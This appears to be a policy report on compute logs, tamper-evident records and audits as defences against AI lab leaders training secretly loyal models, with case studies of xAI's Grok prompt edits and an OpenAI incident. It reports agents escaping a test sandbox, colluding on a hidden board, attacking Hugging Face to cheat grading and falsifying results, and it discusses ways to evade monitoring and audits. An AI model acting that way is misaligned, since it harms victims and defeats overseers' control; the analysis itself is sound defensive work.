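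Giving a model a secret loyalty might take far less compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP for each token and each active parameter, meaning each of the model's adjustable numbers that it uses for that token. For a fine-tuning run on a billion tokens, with 10^11 active parameters:

6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

6 × 10^20 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1.5 million chip-seconds ≈ 420 GPU-hours.

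The run would finish in under seven hours on 64 chips and cost about $840 at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier. Asking a model for advice takes even less compute. Running the same model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so one chip at 20% of its rated speed could generate a million tokens, enough for several long books, in about 17 minutes.

| Use of the fleet over two weeks | GPU-hours | Share of the total |
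|---|---|---|
| Private AI workforce on 100,000 chips | 33.6 million | 10% |
| Private experiments on 1,000 chips | 336,000 | 0.1% |
| One fine-tuning run | 420 | 0.0001% |
| A million tokens of advice | 0.3 | Under a millionth of 1% |

A published summary could reveal only the private workforce, and it might not reveal even that. If the chief executive took his 100,000 chips from other research teams, the 64% for capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's example wouldn't change. It would help a good deal if the summary also included the largest share of internal compute that any one person directs.

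The summary's accuracy also matters. Dean and Larsen hope better auditing could reduce the error to 6%, which is about 20 million GPU-hours. An error of that size could hide 60,000 of the private workforce's chips, though not the whole workforce, or about 48,000 fine-tuning runs of the size above.

To rule out a run that small by compute accounting, an auditor would have to account for all but one in 800,000 of the GPU-hours, and power meters are far too imprecise for that. Only complete records of individual jobs could reveal such a run. The lab's systems would have to log every job automatically, with no way for anyone to bypass the logging.

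Someone also has to look at the entry. Suppose an auditor draws 30 entries by Dean and Larsen's method, which favours larger jobs. The chance of opening the fine-tuning run is about 1 in 27,000. If the auditor instead opens 1% of all entries regardless of size, it rises to 1 in 100. A leader might need many attempts to produce a loyalty that survives later training and testing. With 200 attempts, the auditor would have an 87% chance of opening at least one:

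1 − (1 − 0.01)^200 ≈ 0.87

This is only the chance that a reviewer sees a relevant entry, and the reviewer might not understand it. It might be better for a reviewer to examine every job that changes the weights of a model other people will use, even if the job lasts only an hour.

### Records that the chief executive can't quietly rewrite

A tamper-evident log is one in which outsiders can detect later changes or deletions, and a usual way to build it is a hash chain. For each new entry, the logging program computes a hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

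hash 501 = H(entry 501, hash 500)

Here H is the hash function. If someone later replaces the user's name in entry 500, hash 500 changes. Hash 501 depends on it and changes too, as does every hash after that.

The hash chain alone does little against a person who controls the whole log, because they can alter an entry and recompute every hash that follows. Regularly depositing the latest hash with an independent body would expose this, because the rewritten chain would no longer match the deposited hashes. A typical hash is 32 bytes long, so hourly deposits would take up about 280 kilobytes a year. Someone could still change an entry undetected before the next hourly deposit.

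Hashes can prove that someone has destroyed a record, but they can't restore it. For training data, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends write-once storage, which lets people add data but not alter it. It also recommends keeping copies in several places and requiring several people to authorise any change. A lab could protect its compute log in the same way and keep an encrypted copy outside the company, as long as the company doesn't hold the only key.

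Labs can also fingerprint models. Davidson and colleagues propose hashing a model's weights immediately after training and storing the hash in several safe places. Banerjee and Aarne propose that labs periodically check that the model in service still matches. Combined with a compute log, these checks would make a hidden fine-tuning run harder to exploit. The run would change the weights, so the hash of the model that users receive wouldn't correspond to any logged job. The auditor could tell from the mismatch that an entry was missing, without having to find 420 GPU-hours among 336 million.

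This check works best on finished models. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no stable fingerprint to compare, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving a snapshot at every step would create major storage bottlenecks. A leader could also secretly add the harmful data to an official training run, and the fingerprints would still match. A model that the leader used only in private might never go through the check.

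The log must also cover all of the lab's compute. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic has acknowledged simple ways to disable its own monitoring. An executive with administrative rights could presumably disable monitoring too.

### Approvers, readers and whistleblowers

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, one team describes how a model should behave, and another writes general code for turning such descriptions into training data. Two more teams produce the data and train the model. More than one person would review all the code, although two people could still conspire. The same principle suggests that whoever runs the scheduler shouldn't be able to edit the log.

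Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to approve a model before the lab deploys it, and would record who approved it, what tests it went through and how it was supposed to behave. The record would supply the approval field that Dean and Larsen's scheme lacks.

Such rules are hardest to enforce against executives because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" access to training systems, under which no one is trusted by default, explicitly including executives. Some emergencies may still justify an override, but a sensible rule would require that a second person confirm it and that an outside reader be notified at once.

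Dividing the work between teams is a much weaker check if the chief executive's AI systems staff all of them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want different human teams to control different stages even after AI can do all the work. But those people would rely on AI for advice. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. They suggest testing human approvers by slipping in deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. US airport security uses a similar method, adding fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images.

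Auditors could test the people who read a compute log by planting a few false entries that resemble an unauthorised fine-tuning run. Without such tests, a long period with no alarms might mean only that nobody was reading carefully.

Banerjee and Aarne warn that keeping teams apart can also reduce productivity and concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole process. An engineer who sees only one stage might never realise that her work served a hidden purpose. Letting many employees read the log would give them some of that understanding, but it would also make a leak more likely.

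An auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss has good reason to avoid awkward findings. A company's board can in principle dismiss the chief executive, but when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, he was back within days. Evaluators who depend on a company's consent are also in a weak position. Pistillo and colleagues report that an independent assessment of AI research at Anthropic in autumn 2026 dropped a planned check of safety compute midway, and that most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A leader seeking power would want the same freedom to narrow an inquiry, though neither fact implies that anyone at Anthropic was seeking power. The people who check the logs need funding that the company can't cut off and a legal or contractual right to see the records. It would also be safer to have several of them, from institutions that don't answer to the same person.

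Davidson and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a backup for when other kinds of transparency fail. A log could make whistleblowers much more effective. An employee could give an outside reader a date and an entry number, and the reader could check the record without relying on the employee's memory or asking her to carry documents out of the building. She could also reveal anything missing from the log, such as a cluster the company never connected to it.

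Her legal protection is uncertain, however, because the conduct she reports may not be a crime. Banerjee and Aarne say courts haven't tested whether the main US law on computer crime covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. California's whistleblower laws might not protect her either if she has no safety role. A law that explicitly banned secret loyalties and protected anyone who reported one would remove much of the doubt.

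Davidson and colleagues also propose configuring AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. This could be valuable at a lab with few human employees left. A leader could avoid triggering an alert by using a version without safeguards, which is another reason to keep careful records of who uses those versions.

### If the leaders stop the logging

A chief executive trying to seize power would presumably be willing to switch off a log. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they propose. Protections required by a contract or a regulator would be harder to remove. Other powerful people would lose from a cut in transparency and could resist it. A leader would also find it harder to justify scrapping a system that takes researchers almost no time.

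They also argue that many people who might seize power are opportunists who wouldn't work towards it for years. In one example, a leader starts to consider a coup only after a superintelligent model without safeguards points out that it is the best way to achieve his aims and suggests a plan with plausible deniability. If he couldn't use such a model alone and without a record, the idea might never come up. Logs could plausibly deter a leader who drifts towards abuse, since he would know that every early step left evidence. They would do little to stop someone who already had a plan and expected to be beyond the reach of the law when it succeeded.

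A halt in logging can also warn outsiders. If they expect a hash every hour, they will notice when the deposits stop, even if everyone inside the company keeps quiet. But this works only if the system is reliable. If 1% of hourly deposits failed for innocent reasons, there would be about 88 failures a year, and one more would cause little concern. The rules would need to set how long a gap can last and what happens next, such as an immediate inspection. A leader who stopped the log would probably have an excuse, such as a cyberattack. Davidson and colleagues expect scrutiny to weaken in a crisis, which is when such an excuse would be most convincing.

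Even a log that nobody tampers with could reach outside readers too late. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone produces three years' worth of progress at recent rates. At that speed, nine times the recent rate, two weeks would bring about four months of progress. Summaries every two weeks might arrive after a leader had gained a decisive advantage. Outside readers would need immediate notice of a few important events, such as the first use of a new model or a change in who can use it.

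Company lawyers have a different reason to resist detailed records, because a court could subpoena the logs and use them as evidence against the company, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious drawback for a voluntary scheme, and it also gives a dishonest leader a respectable argument for deleting records. Davidson and colleagues mention legal liability as one of the grounds on which a chief executive might demand access without monitoring. If the law required the log, the company would no longer have a choice. Lawmakers could reduce the company's legal exposure by keeping most entries out of unrelated commercial lawsuits, but it would be a mistake to exclude them from cases about misuse of the models.

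### True entries that reveal very little

A log can work as intended without revealing that a model is being trained to be loyal to the lab's chief executive. For example, an entry might record that an agent used 420 GPU-hours to fine-tune the lab's next model on a dataset called "safety-mix-3". The entry could be accurate in every field, with an intact hash chain and approval from the right team, even if the dataset also contained examples that train this loyalty.

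*AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends giving auditors more than a list of jobs. They would have access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the code, its change history and other relevant logs. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning test models from outside mostly failed to reveal a secret loyalty, and that checking the training data worked better.

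Reading the data may not be enough either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which an AI reviewer failed to filter out the harmful examples even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker could spread the change over several stages of training, each of which might look innocent on its own. An attacker could also compromise the monitoring systems that labs rely on.

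*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* concludes that governance and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, but that secret ones require technical solutions because they are meant to evade oversight. This is a good argument against relying on a compute log alone, but developers still have reason to keep one, since technical auditors have to know which training jobs took place before they can examine the data and code behind them.

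A log could also help an auditor trace a secret loyalty from one model to the next. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes scenarios in which secretly loyal systems automate AI research and tamper with training so that their successors share the loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, also treats corrupted training data as a way to install loyalties that help someone seize power. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each piece of artificial training data. If an auditor discovered a loyalty in one model, and the records showed that it had written data for two successors and for the monitor that checks them, the auditor would know to examine those three systems too. Without those records, the lab might have to suspect everything it had trained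 since.

### How speculative is the threat?

Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup. Davidson and colleagues say all three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. Singular and secret loyalties also become dangerous mainly after governments or armies deploy the systems widely. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne still thought models lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme for someone, but that models might soon acquire them.

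Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers and rate insiders as moderately likely, but single out executives for particular scrutiny. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability creates substantial risk. Those cases show that executives can deceive regulators and investors for years, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely an executive is to attempt to take over a country.

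Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, also argues that defenders have structural advantages, though he thinks more work is needed. This is reassuring about outside attackers, who have to get past a lab's security. But the security team works for the chief executive, who would therefore have any advantage that comes from controlling the lab's own systems.

The uncertainty is a good reason to reject expensive measures that would be useful only against a coup, but a basic log would also help against other threats. An auditor could use the same records to look for an agent that pursues its own goals, an employee who steals compute or an executive who builds a private AI workforce, because all three would leave similar traces. Measures aimed specifically at executives, such as outside hash deposits and a second approval for overrides, add fairly little to the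 cost. Full access to training data and code is a much bigger demand, and the case for it depends more on how capable the models have become.

Waiting for stronger evidence could make these protections politically harder to adopt. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders have an interest in them while nobody knows who will be able to seize power. Once one lab has a clear lead, its chief executive will know that the rules bind him more than anyone else, and he may have fewer human employees left who could insist on them.

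## Two incidents that show what records catch and miss

Logs have not yet been tested against a lab leader trying to seize power, but two lesser failures give some idea of how they might perform. In 2025, individual employees at xAI twice changed the instructions of the company's chatbot without permission, according to xAI. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, without anyone directing them to. Both companies had records of what was happening, but outsiders noticed the damage first.

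### The changes to Grok

xAI, now SpaceXAI, gives its chatbot Grok a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's question. In February 2025, an employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that say Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who founded xAI, spread misinformation. xAI let users read the prompt, and several of them pointed out the new line on X. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes the explanation from Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder. He said the employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it, that xAI reversed it once people complained, and that Musk was not involved. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he added.

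Publishing the prompt did let people outside xAI catch the change. But according to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that xAI's own code reviewers had missed it.

On 14 May, Grok spent several hours bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed again, this time from the answers. xAI said an employee had violated company policy by making a change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI dated the change to about 3:15 that morning and said that whoever made it had bypassed the review process. The company evidently had some record of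 the edit and consulted it after the public had seen the results.

xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on each change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees altering the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems missed (Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* lists all of these). The publishing promise seems to have lasted. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full text, while Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing about the system prompts of their frontier models.

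But the published record had gaps. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, and xAI blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as tracing the fault to an update to an "upstream code path". Simon Willison, a software developer, noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed was missing from the company's published prompt history. Staff were updating that history by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live.

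### What would have recorded the edits

Rewriting a line of a prompt uses essentially no chip time. The longer prompt does add a little work to each reply. Take the model from the earlier example, with 10^11 active parameters and chips running at 20% of their rated speed. For a line of 20 tokens:

2 × 10^11 × 20 = 4 × 10^12 FLOP ≈ 0.02 seconds on one H100.

That comes to about 56 GPU-hours over ten million replies, less than a seventh of what the secret fine-tuning run in the previous section would need. The figure would probably be lower, because developers often process the shared part of a prompt once and reuse the result. A compute log would list the replies as ordinary service to customers, with the correct model, before and after the edit. Fingerprinting the model's weights wouldn't detect the edit, since changing the prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

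A separate record of changes to the model's instructions would catch the edits. Each entry would hold the old and new wording, the time, the account that made the change and the person who approved it. A hundred changes a day at 10 kilobytes each would take up only about 365 megabytes a year.

xAI already had a review process in May, and someone got round it, so a record at the point of approval isn't enough. The software that serves the model could also compute a hash of the instructions that actually reach it, and raise an alarm if the hash matched no approved version. This would probably have caught the July fault too, provided that the software took the hash after the upstream code had added its text. Prompts often include parts that vary, such as the date, so the software would need to hash the fixed parts separately.

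A record like this would have helped outsiders judge Babuschkin's statement about Musk, which they had to take on trust. Nothing in the reports contradicts him. But the February edit shielded the company's founder from criticism, and when an edit does that, it matters whether an independent person can look up who made and approved it. However, a chief executive's spoken order, like Brin's interventions at Google, would appear under someone else's name.

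Publishing system prompts also works only for the versions of a model that the public uses. A leader with private access to a model could write any system prompt, or type instructions into the conversation. To catch this, a lab would also have to record changes to the system prompts of internal versions and keep the conversation transcripts.

### From the first warnings to the attribution

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents being tested escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets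 for other developers. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
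| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an evaluation, and the on-call team advises that the evaluation needn't stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal software server. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
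| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the company's own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face. |

OpenAI therefore identified its own agents as the likely attackers nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the June alert. Hugging Face's announcement didn't prompt OpenAI to check its agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

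The discovery also depended partly on luck. The 19 July alert concerned agent activity inside OpenAI that was not part of the Hugging Face attack. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the attack.

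### Which records existed, and who was reading them

OpenAI had plenty of evidence before the attack. Its security tools recorded suspicious network activity, and it kept transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The message board was on one of OpenAI's servers.

Few people or systems were checking this evidence for signs of danger. OpenAI says it had long monitored chains of thought, but had focused mainly on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research workloads such as these tests. People did read the security alerts, but they treated each one as a separate problem. An internal team had seen the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered.

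Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents had been discussing how to cheat since 8 July and were explicit about it in their reasoning. But OpenAI built this monitoring knowing what it had to find, and an alert would have achieved little if staff had again let the tests continue.

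A compute log of the kind Dean and Larsen propose would probably not have revealed the attack. The agents were running an authorised evaluation on authorised chips, so an entry listing the correct model, purpose and GPU-hours would have been true. If the entry included a transcript, as the scheme generally requires for internal inference, a reader could have found the attack there, but OpenAI already had the transcripts.

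The log would have been more useful for the clean-up. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family. On 29 July they found and shut down another, little-used version from the same family. With a complete record of which model each job used, they could have found it in a single search. OpenAI is now developing a tool to find and halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, which needs much the same information.

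### What investigators could reconstruct

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working from the transcripts and a copy of the message board. They could work out which agent started the board, how the agents divided the work, why they joined the attack, and roughly when each stage happened. To see how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the dataset contained a little over 90% of the activity itself.

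The gaps are instructive:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators devised a way to estimate them and checked it against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.
- Many transcripts lacked small sections, often because a container (the isolated software environment in which an agent works) had reset.
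- A large number of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. A job record that included who or what ended each job might have answered this.
- At least 96 transcripts contained results that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they couldn't exclude subtler ones.

OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the monitors use a different record. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

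The investigators also could not completely rule out that agents had altered the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server. Regular deposits of hashes with an outside body would have let the investigators check whether entries from before that date had been altered, but not whether results were already false when the system recorded them.

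OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators saw. It set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, then added a much larger set after the investigators pointed out the limits of the first. The additional transcripts significantly changed their account. The investigators praise OpenAI for being forthcoming, but it could redact non-public information, and its safeguards and response were out of scope, so the investigation couldn't examine why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. That would require a record of decisions as well as of the agents' actions.

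### Reading in time

The Hugging Face attack also moved faster than most review schedules. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. An auditor reading the log every two weeks, or even daily, might have explained the attack well afterwards but could not have stopped it.

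AI tools can read fast enough to make reviewing a large collection of transcripts practical. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, they would total 6.5 billion tokens, which would take one person about 160 working years to read. The investigators' AI tools could initially process 40 million tokens a minute, enough to get through the whole collection in under three hours, and OpenAI later raised that limit tenfold.

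Reliability is more of a problem. Wijk and colleagues found that their AI tools overlooked a lot of data in one early analysis and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it was misleading them. The danger would be greater if the models reading the log shared a secret loyalty.

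OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it pages someone at any hour, and if the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers. Setting a deadline after which work stops by default seems the most useful part of the plan, because on 27 June the default was to continue.

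Under such a rule, if a lab had 30,000 agents at work and one false alert a day for every thousand agents, it would get 30 false alerts a day, and each could halt an experiment. Staff under pressure to finish their research would have a strong incentive to dismiss alerts quickly. An outside reader could sample the dismissed alerts to catch a pattern of careless dismissals, but would not catch the first serious error that way.

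The delay can be far longer when no victim speaks up. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government in September. OpenAI could have discovered the access earlier by reading its records sooner, but only a duty to notify would have shortened the delay between discovery and notification. Even a strict legal deadline that runs from discovery gives a company no reason to look for incidents sooner.

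### Should an incident start a wider duty to log?

xAI responded to the second unauthorised change by promising stricter review of its prompts, and OpenAI responded to the attack by extending its monitoring to research workloads.

The sequence of events at xAI offers some support for using an incident to trigger record-keeping requirements. If xAI had been required after the February edit to keep a complete record of changes and compare it with the live prompt, it might have caught the May edit before users did. An incident trigger can work reasonably well for small failures that recur.

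A duty to keep records that begins only when an incident is discovered or disclosed starts too late for a first serious failure. If it had begun when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it would have started three days after the attack ended and seven weeks after agents first used the internet without permission. The investigators had good transcripts only because OpenAI had kept them for its own reasons. In the Medicare case, a duty triggered by the company's own discovery would have begun in August, when the access was already at least a month old.

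A low threshold for what counts as an incident would reduce this problem but make the trigger nearly redundant. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If any of these could trigger the duty, most large developers would probably be under it already, and a fixed start date would be simpler.

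As suggested earlier, incidents are better used as triggers for opening an existing log to outsiders. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers, with access to the models and the training data, to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. One reader of the LessWrong version of the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's terms of access and suggested that the law should compel companies to submit to an investigation once an incident passes a set severity. Such a law could let the investigators choose which dates and records to examine. It could also require the company to preserve everything from when it first suspects a problem, which at OpenAI would have been 27 June at the latest.

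## Who would read the logs: the White House accord and the risk of government misuse

If a law required AI labs to show their compute logs to the government, a rule meant to stop a few company leaders from gathering power could help a few officials do the same. People who support logging because they worry about concentrated power should take this objection seriously, since it rests on the same concern. The United States began building new oversight of its labs in September 2026, and the arrangements so far suggest who would receive the logs if Congress made them compulsory.

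### What the accord covers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company promises to:

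- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well;
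- designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

None of the four mentions compute, and a company could keep all of them without recording how it divides its chips. An auditor might still ask for job records, because without a list of what is running, it is hard to confirm that monitoring covers every model. However, the accord leaves the method open. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single way of testing.

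The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the commitments don't require companies to send them to the government, so the accord as written gives officials little new leverage. It is also a weak check on a lab's own leaders. Companies promise controls that ensure their technology "behaves as intended", but a model that the chief executive had made secretly loyal to himself would meet that standard. An independent committee might still notice the loyalty, but a founder who holds most of the votes in a company can usually replace its directors.

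In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to review frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as an apparent move away from such reviews and towards what the president called "self-policing".

### Clayton's task force

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. In October, the job went to the task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of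 defence, will build the system for labs' warnings to the government. The other two vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office.

After the incident with Anthropic's visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The task force held its first official meeting two days later, on 15 October, and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists "model control and accountability" among the report's three subjects. That phrase could include control by a lab's own leaders, but it could just as easily mean only models that escape everyone's control.

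On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each board committee will aim to meet by then. Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) adds that there is no date for finishing an audit and no clear penalty for missing a deadline. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February, so it may well have to write its recommendations before the auditors have any findings.

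The arrangement could become compulsory, as its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law. The task force is already considering compulsory incident reports, and UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*, relaying Deutsche Welle, says its charter also mentions automated alerts. These could be harmless if a lab's systems report only that a safeguard has failed, but intrusive if they transmit a live feed of every job, which would in effect give the government a compute log.

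Officials could extend the task force or transfer its functions to a government agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The same officials expect industry to remain the main manager of AI risks.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Earlier in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had each pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab instead of visiting for a single test. These pledges go further than the accord on access. The accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but the text doesn't settle what the auditor may see. With the access Anthropic has promised, its evaluators should be able to trace an odd log entry to the people and code behind it.

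Public evidence of progress is limited and not especially encouraging. OpenAI can still choose which of its staff Apollo Research may interview, and the autumn assessment at Anthropic dropped its check of safety compute. Neither arrangement clearly provides the permanent, staff-level access that the pledges suggested.

Embedded evaluators can examine a lab without giving officials a copy of its records, which appeals to people who distrust the government. But the evaluators need the lab's consent. If a law required labs to admit them, someone would have to decide which evaluators qualified, and an administration that controlled that decision could place its own people inside every frontier developer.

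### How access could become control

If Congress required every large developer to send its full compute log to an office in the executive branch, the most immediate danger would be to customers. A log that followed Dean and Larsen's scheme would let officials see how heavily a newspaper, an opposition campaign or a law firm suing the government used a model, and sometimes what the customer asked. The warnings from Baker and colleagues about sensitive prompts and from Reuel and colleagues about surveillance apply here.

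This part of the objection is fairly easy to meet. Someone checking a training cap or a chief executive's private projects rarely needs to know which customer sent which prompt. The company could replace customers' names with codes and keep the key. Limiting verification to very large workloads, as Baker and colleagues propose, would also protect most users, but it would miss the small jobs that matter most for checking a lab's leaders.

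Logs could also give officials leverage over the labs, because a very detailed record will contain mistakes. At 7,200 jobs a day, the rate on Meta's larger research cluster, a lab would make about 2.6 million entries a year. If one in a thousand had the wrong label, the lab would have 2,600 false entries and, with a maximum fine of $1 million each, would in theory face $2.6 billion in penalties. No sensible court would impose that for clerical errors, but an official who wanted a concession might only need to threaten an investigation. A rule that protects companies when they correct errors in good faith, like the one in the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would remove much of this leverage.

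Logs that show the timing of training runs would add to the risk of misuse. An official who could see that a lab had 100,000 chips on a run due to finish in three weeks would know when an inspection would hurt the lab most. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping that run would waste $4.8 million a day in chip time alone.

Officials who can read the logs could use that leverage against one firm and leave the others alone. Suppose five labs make errors at the same rate, and officials investigate only the one whose chief executive has criticised the president. Even if every finding were accurate, the other four would learn to keep quiet. Officials could also pass what they read to a competitor they favour.

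A new group at the Justice Department could concentrate discretion over such cases among a few officials. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will organise the department's civil and criminal enforcement involving AI and be its main contact with Clayton's task force. It can ask federal prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle. These notifications are a normal way to stop offices from duplicating work, but they would also make it easier for political appointees to speed up some cases and delay others.

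Government misuse of the logs could end with a head of state seizing power, a danger that Davidson and colleagues take as seriously as a coup by a lab's leader. A president could learn from a complete log which lab had the best unreleased model, who could use it and whose instructions its agents followed. A watchdog needs those facts to spot a dangerous lab leader, but the president could use them to decide whom to pressure or replace. He might then demand exclusive access to the model, or a model secretly loyal to him, and the office meant to warn of such abuses would work for him.

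### How much would logs add to a government's power?

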